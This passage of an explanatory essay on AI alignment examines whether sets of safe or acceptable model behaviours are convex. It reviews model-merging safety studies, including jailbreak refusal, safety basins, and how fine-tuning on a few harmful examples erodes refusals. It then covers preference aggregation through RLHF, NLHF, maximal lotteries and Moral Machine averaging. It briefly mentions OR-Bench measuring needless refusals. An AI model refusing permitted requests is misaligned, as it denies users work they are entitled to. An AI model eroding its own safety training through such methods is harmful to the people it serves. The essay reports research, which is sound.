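| Their own merging method, RESM | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Merging therefore did better only with a more complicated method. RESM's gain in harmlessness on Llama also came entirely from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model avoids needless refusals. The OR-Bench score rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the SaladBench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9.

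### When one safety skill overwrites another

Parents can also have different safety skills. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They then averaged the two models' weights equally. The last column below shows the average of the parents' scores, which is what a coin-toss mixture of the two would achieve.

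| | Rating model | Refusing model | Weight average | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct harm ratings | 77.0% | 0.8% | 12.7% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreaks refused | 0.8% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 44.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0% | 73.8% | 81.0% | 86.9% |

The merged model kept most of its ability to refuse but lost most of its ability to rate harm. In each layer, refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as harm-rating training, perhaps because the refusal dataset was about 29 times larger. But when Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal dataset to the size of the harm-rating one, the averaged model still rated only 10.5% of prompts correctly and refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks.

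Neither parent had both skills, so this is not a clean counterexample to convexity. If acceptable means refusing most jailbreaks, the rating model was never acceptable, and if it means having either skill, the merged model arguably still is. The experiment does show that a developer cannot predict a merged model's behavior by averaging its parents' scores.

### The safety basin

If small changes to a safe model's weights leave it safe, merging it with a model with similar weights should be safe too. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such changes on four open models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. The researchers moved each model's weights in random directions and checked whether it still refused harmful requests. The models refused about as reliably as before up to a certain distance, beyond which refusal collapsed almost all at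 once. The paper calls the region within that distance a "safety basin". General ability, by contrast, declined gradually.

Later work has repeated and refined the finding. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the basin in versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and found that its size depended on the fine-tuning method. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model can move much further along the direction from its unaligned version to its aligned one than along harmful directions before it becomes unsafe. A basin that is wider in some directions than others can still be convex, as a long, thin ellipse is.

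The basin also depends on what researchers measure. Peng and colleagues found that refusal stayed reliable for some distance as they moved Llama 2's chat model back toward its base model. On the same kind of line, Gemma and Qwen lost most or all of their improvement on ToxiGen within the first tenth of the distance. Both the models and the tests differed, so it is unclear which explains the contrast. Still, a model in a wide basin for refusal may be near the edge on another measure.

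Most of these experiments follow straight lines outward from a single aligned model. If the models along each line were safe up to a single edge and unsafe beyond it, the basin would be star-shaped, like the nearest-prototype regions discussed earlier, but not necessarily convex. To test whether it is convex, researchers would have to merge pairs of safe models near the edge.

### Does one bad model spoil the merge?

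When one parent is unsafe, the results vary. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods passed on misalignment along with expertise. They reduced the problem by generating safety examples and using them, with examples from the experts' fields, to choose how to merge. Merging can also make the unsafe parent safer. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* merged an aligned model with versions of Llama 3 that specialized in medicine and finance and had lost some of their safety training. The merged models were substantially safer than the specialized ones, with little or no loss of expertise.

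These findings don't conflict, because a merged model can be safe or unsafe depending on the parents and their weights. Neither finding is evidence about whether the safe set is convex.

### What can tests along a line show?

One unsafe merge of two safe models would prove that the safe set is not convex, if the difference was too large to be noise. Safe merges can't prove that the set is convex, however many there are, because an unsafe stretch could lie between two tested points. In the Gemma sweep, toxicity changed most between weights of 0.9 and 1, where there were no tests.

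The number of dimensions makes this worse. Peng and colleagues usually averaged their results over three random directions, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) used 100. But in n dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is about √(2/(πn)), or about 0.00001 for a model with seven billion weights. A random step therefore moves the model very little along any particular harmful direction, while fine-tuning can follow that direction. This helps explain how a model can stay safe after large random changes even though, as Peng and colleagues note, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undermined Llama 2's refusals.

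The testing at each point is also limited. Peng and colleagues used 80 harmful prompts per point and counted refusals by searching for key phrases. Even if a model refuses all 80, its true failure rate on similar prompts could be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level, and other prompts may expose other failures. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may show unsafe behavior that neither parent had, and that testing one skill at a time can miss problems that appear when a task needs several.

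A developer who wants to release one merged model needs only that model to be safe, whether or not the whole safe set is convex, and can test it as thoroughly as a newly trained one. If the developer needs a guarantee based on the parents' harm rates, they can use a coin-toss mixture instead, but must then store both models.

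## Combining the preferences of many people

The set of behaviors that a majority accepts may not be convex, even when each person's set is. Suppose three people judge how much detail an assistant should give about a sensitive subject, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything). A accepts any level, B accepts only levels from 0 to 1, and C accepts only levels from 3 to 4. Blending two levels here means taking their pointwise average, the level halfway between them. Each person's set is an unbroken interval, so it is convex. But a majority accepts both ends of the scale (A and B at the bottom, A and C at the top), while only A accepts the levels between 1 and 3.

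### Majority and unanimous acceptance

The set of options that everyone accepts is the intersection of the individual sets, so it is convex if each of them is. In this example, however, it is empty. The options that a majority accepts are those that A and B both accept, or A and C, or B and C. This set is a union of convex sets, so it may not be convex.

It would help to have an option, p, that everybody accepts. Anyone who accepts another option x also accepts everything between x and p, so moving from x toward p never loses a supporter. On a line, the options that a majority accepts therefore form a single interval. In more dimensions, they form a set that is star-shaped around p but not necessarily convex.

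*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to decide which options a society should permit when each person both ranks the options and states which are acceptable. One of its datasets has 319 cases, each with four AI-written responses to an ethical prompt. In 175 of them, at least one response had everyone's approval. But no option had everyone's approval in nine datasets from political elections, or in any of 60 cases built from a survey of 301 people about who should receive a kidney.

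Majority approval also doesn't protect a minority with a strong objection, so Dong and colleagues consider a proportional veto. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if all its members reject it and prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to it. Suppose B always wants less detail and C always wants more. B is a third of the voters and can block every level above 8/3, because B prefers more than two-thirds of the scale to any such level. C can likewise block every level below 4/3.

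| Rule | Permitted levels of detail |
|---|---|
| Everyone accepts | none |
| A majority accepts | 0 to 1 and 3 to 4 |
| Proportional veto | 4/3 to 8/3 |
| Approval-weighted veto | none |

In this example, the proportional veto permits only levels that the majority rejects. It also permitted a response with less than half the voters' approval in 52 of the 319 AI cases, while majority rule permitted a response that a minority could have vetoed in 50. Dong and colleagues favor the approval-weighted veto, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve the option, instead of with all voters. Every option it permits has the approval of at least half the voters, but it may permit nothing, as in this example. Dong and colleagues also point out that the proportional veto can produce a non-convex set when the options fill a continuous space.

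### Averaging 1.3 million moral opinions

Another approach is to average people's preferences and pick the best option by that average. This is the fourth blend from the drug example, in which the designer averages objectives. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applies this approach to data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should sacrifice. The data contain about 18 million choices by 1.3 million people.

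Each outcome x is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many people of each type would die and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. Each voter has a list of weights β, and the voter's score for an outcome is the weighted sum β·x. The model assumes that the voter chooses x over z with probability Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The algorithm finds the weights that best fit each voter's choices, then averages all the weight lists into one, β̄. In an emergency, the car would not have time to evaluate a million models, so it would use this average and choose the outcome with the highest β̄·x.

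Convexity guarantees that the car follows any unanimous preference between two outcomes. The weights that rank x above z satisfy β·(x − z) > 0, so they form a half-space. A half-space is convex, so if every voter's weights are in it, their average is too. When voters disagree, averaging may produce an outcome that nobody ranked first, as it did with the two physicians.

Noothigattu and colleagues found that the averaged model and a vote among the individual models gave the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore lost little information from the individual models, but this comparison doesn't test how well those models represented people. Visitors made about 14 choices each, so many different lists of 23 weights would fit a typical visitor's answers. In a simulation with only ten features, models learned from 30 choices per voter found the right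 winner 84.3% of the time. Voters also have unequal influence, because a voter who chooses more predictably gets larger weights, which pull the average further.

### How averaging shrinks a minority's share

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how often this method picks the outcome a minority prefers. They assume two groups, with identical preferences within each group. The minority is a share α of the population, and every voter's weight list, as a vector, has length one. They draw outcomes from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so the probability that two voters disagree about a random pair of outcomes is the angle between their weight lists divided by 180°.

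The average lies between the two groups' weight lists but closer to the majority's. The minority wins a dispute when the average disagrees with the majority, so its share of disputes is the angle between the average and the majority, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 30%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
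| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins less the more the groups disagree. When the two groups' weights are exact opposites, including the minority's weights shortens the average vector but doesn't change its direction, so the car always does what the majority prefers.

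Dishonest reporting makes this worse. Suppose the majority's true weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). If everyone is honest, the average is (0.7, 0.3). But if the majority reports roughly (0.90, −0.43), the average becomes (0.63, 0), which points in exactly the direction the majority wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's report in this way. The majority therefore wins every dispute whenever the reports are stable, meaning that neither group wants to change its own. If the two groups' true weights are close enough to opposite, no stable pair of reports exists.

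This result requires the majority to know the minority's size and report, and visitors to the Moral Machine knew neither. They also answered questions about particular accidents and could not enter weights directly. The case where everyone reports honestly should therefore worry a designer more, because it requires no manipulation.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Random dictatorship is a coin-toss mixture that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so the minority gets its 30% share on average. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only when it decides the outcome. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) instead uses voting rules designed to give groups their share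 over a series of decisions.

### One reward model for a mixed population

Chatbot developers rarely average people's weights deliberately. In RLHF, they usually pool everybody's comparisons and fit one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. The argument goes as follows:

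1. As in Safe RLHF, the model predicts which of two answers people prefer from the difference between their rewards.
2. Training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted total of wins against the others equals its actual total.
3. If x has a higher reward than y, the model predicts that x does better than y against every third answer, and that x beats y more than half the time. Its predicted total is therefore higher.
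4. By step 2, its actual total is higher too, so the rewards put the answers in Borda order.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any reward.

An example adapted from the same paper has three groups of users and three possible answers to a question. The first three rows give each answer's value to each group. An answer's total win rate is the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other two.

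| | Detailed answer | Short answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of users | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of users | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Total win rate | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |

The reward model ranks the short answer highest, although only 30% of users put it first. 60% of users prefer the detailed answer to each of the others, and its average value is more than twice as high. The short answer wins because 90% of users prefer it to a refusal. If the developer had not collected comparisons with refusals, the detailed answer would win. It would also win if the largest group falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the short answer, since the short answer's total would then drop to 0.7.

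Comparisons do not record how strongly people feel, or which answers they find acceptable. If the largest group accepts only the detailed answer, the reward model has chosen an answer that most people reject. Nor can any other method reliably recover average values from these data. Suppose an old answer is worth 0 to everyone, and a new one is worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. If the new answer were worth 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but the comparisons would be identical.

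Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both preferred a harmful response to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. When they instead ranked responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, the rate fell to 13.4%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking responses this way is closer to requiring unanimity, because a response ranks well only if hardly any rater would score it badly.

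### Lotteries when majorities disagree with each other

Majority votes can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equal groups rank the answers P, Q and R. The first prefers P to Q to R, the second Q to R to P, and the third R to P to Q. Then two-thirds of people prefer P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. Whichever answer the developer picks, most people would rather have another one.

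A maximal lottery solves this by choosing answers at random, with probabilities set so that people prefer its answer to one drawn from any other lottery at least as often as the reverse. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) traces the idea to a 1984 paper by Fishburn. In the example, each answer gets a probability of 1/3. When the majorities are unequal, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If P beats Q by 20 percentage points, Q beats R by 40 and R beats P by 60, the probabilities are 1/3 for P, 1/2 for Q and 1/6 for R.

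Such a lottery always exists because the set of lotteries is convex. In a game where two players each propose a single answer and the more popular one wins, every answer in a cycle loses to another. But if the players may randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The theorem requires that a coin toss between two permitted strategies also be permitted.

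Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this to training a language model. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any other permitted policy, instead of fitting a reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that for a single prompt with no restriction on the policy, the solution is the maximal lottery. By contrast, in a simulation from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF returned the same arbitrary color every time.

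But maximal lotteries do not divide decisions among groups as random dictatorship does. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. With the three groups above, it would always pick the detailed answer, and the 40% of users who like that answer least would never get anything else. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that adding near-copies of an answer can change the lottery, however close the copies are.

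### How far can each method fall short?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average value users get from each method with the best average any policy could achieve. In its model, each user gives each answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where u(x) is the value the user gives x and β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. When β is 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

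Even unlimited comparisons cannot guarantee the best average value if each user makes only one. For example, with β = 5, suppose 1% of users value a special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 99% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at about 0.004. Every comparison splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference makes its choices only slightly more predictable than a moderate preference would. The special answer has about 2.5 times the average value of the others, but the data cannot distinguish it from them.

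The table shows the share of the best average value that each method is guaranteed to reach, with no limit on how much training can change the model.

| Method | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | 39% | 20% |
| RLHF (Borda count) | 16% | 4% |

With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee more than NLHF does. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's worst case is worse than NLHF's, but it may be better than the RLHF figures, which are the best guarantees they prove.

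In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behavior. NLHF keeps its guarantee under such a limit, but RLHF's worst case gets exponentially worse as β grows. A single reward model cannot fit all the comparisons of a mixed population, so it fits the common ones at the expense of the rare ones. If the limit effectively restricts the policy to two answers that people rarely compared, the reward model may score the far worse one higher.

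The proof for NLHF starts from the fact that its policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value. A bound on the win rate in terms of average values shows that a policy with a very low average value would win less than half the time against that one. The proof uses only one property of the limit on training, that the permitted policies form a closed convex set. Without this property, an unbeaten policy might not exist.

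All these figures describe worst cases, and typical results could be much better. They also concern the average over all users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that NLHF's guarantee does not extend to particular groups, so a policy can do well on average while serving one group badly.

### Separate models for separate groups

A developer can avoid much of this by training a separate model for each group. Each of the three groups above would then get its favorite answer, just as each context in the hospital example gets its own region.

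But groups often overlap, since a user may belong to one by age, another by language and a third by profession. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* notes that using a separate model for every combination of groups can require up to 2ᴷ models for K groups, or 1,024 for ten, with less data for each. The developer also has to know who made each comparison. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), that information is often missing.

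Giving people separate models also cannot settle a decision that affects everyone. Two passengers can use different chatbots, but the car they share can swerve only one way.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

So far, average value has served as the standard for judging the other methods. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for that standard based on lotteries. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses it to justify training a reward model that adds up users' utilities. Harsanyi assumes that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The social value of a lottery must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

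1. Plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the expected utilities of all the people.
2. A coin toss between two lotteries gives the average of their points, so the set of achievable points is convex.
3. Two lotteries at the same point leave every individual indifferent, so they have the same social value. Social value therefore depends only on the point.
4. Because society ranks lotteries by expected utility, the social value of a coin toss is the average of the two social values. A function on a convex set that turns averages into averages must be a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant.

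If society also has to treat people symmetrically, the weights are equal. (Somebody still has to decide how to compare one person's units of utility with another's.)

Convexity also explains why a designer who can only maximize weighted sums does not miss any good compromises when lotteries are allowed. Suppose two people have three options, with utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Neither of the first two options is better for both people than the third, which is a compromise. But maximizing a weighted sum never selects the compromise, because with weights w and 1 − w it scores 0.4, while one of the extreme options always scores at least 0.5. If the designer may toss a coin between the extremes, both people get an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than the compromise gives them. More generally, if no achievable point in a convex set is better for everyone than some point p,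 then p maximizes a weighted sum with non-negative weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses similar geometry to treat several goals, including maximizing total utility and limiting harm, as optimization over one set of possible impacts on people.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's argument ignores fairness. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. Giving it to the first patient produces utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to the second produces (0, 1). The equal-weight sum is 1 in both cases, and its expected value is also 1 if a fair coin toss decides, so Harsanyi's argument implies that society should be indifferent among all three options. But most people would think the coin toss is better than giving the kidney to the first patient, because it gives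 the second patient a chance.

Diamond therefore rejected the assumption behind step 4, that society must rank lotteries by expected utility. One alternative is to rank them by the expected utility of the worse-off patient, which is 0 for either direct choice and 1/2 for the coin toss. If a fair procedure must give each patient at least a 40% chance, the acceptable lotteries give the first patient a chance between 40% and 60%. This set is convex, even though it contains neither direct choice. Convexity requires blends of acceptable options to be acceptable, but it also allows blends of unacceptable options to be acceptable.

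A defender of Harsanyi can reply that once the coin has landed, one patient has the kidney and the other does not, just as if nobody had tossed it. If fairness still matters at that point, "losing a fair lottery" and "being passed over" are different outcomes and should have different utilities. This preserves the weighted sum, but the coin toss is no longer a mixture of the two original options. The designer would then have to describe every outcome together with the procedure that produced it.

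### When would people accept a lottery?

If everyone accepts answer P and everyone accepts answer Q, a coin toss between them always produces an answer everyone accepts, though someone could still object to the toss itself. But if P and Q each have only majority support, even people who judge a lottery only by its possible results may reject it. Suppose that, of three people, A and B accept level 0 on the scale from 0 to 4, and A and C accept level 4. If each person accepts a lottery only when they accept every possible result, then only A accepts a coin toss between the two levels, even though each level has majority support. If B and C are instead satisfied with an even chance of an acceptable level, everyone accepts the toss. So a designer who knows only people's opinions about the results can't work out whether they would accept the lottery.

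Whether a random choice is acceptable also depends on the reason for it. In the kidney example, choosing by lottery respects the patients' equal claims. But a user who asks an assistant a medical question has a claim to the best available answer, and would have good reason to object if the assistant flipped a coin to choose between that answer and a worse one.

The size of the decision may also matter. Feffer and colleagues cite Gibbard's complaint that random dictatorship leaves too much to chance, and Zeckhauser's doubt that one person's preferences should settle "momentous social decisions". They suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may be such a decision. They also cite Conitzer and colleagues' point that people may trust the judgment of their colleagues more than that of a random member of the public. These are theorists' arguments, not findings about what the public accepts.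 A developer who plans to use lotteries could test whether people accept them by asking people to judge the lottery as well as each answer, and asking again after they have seen which answer they got.
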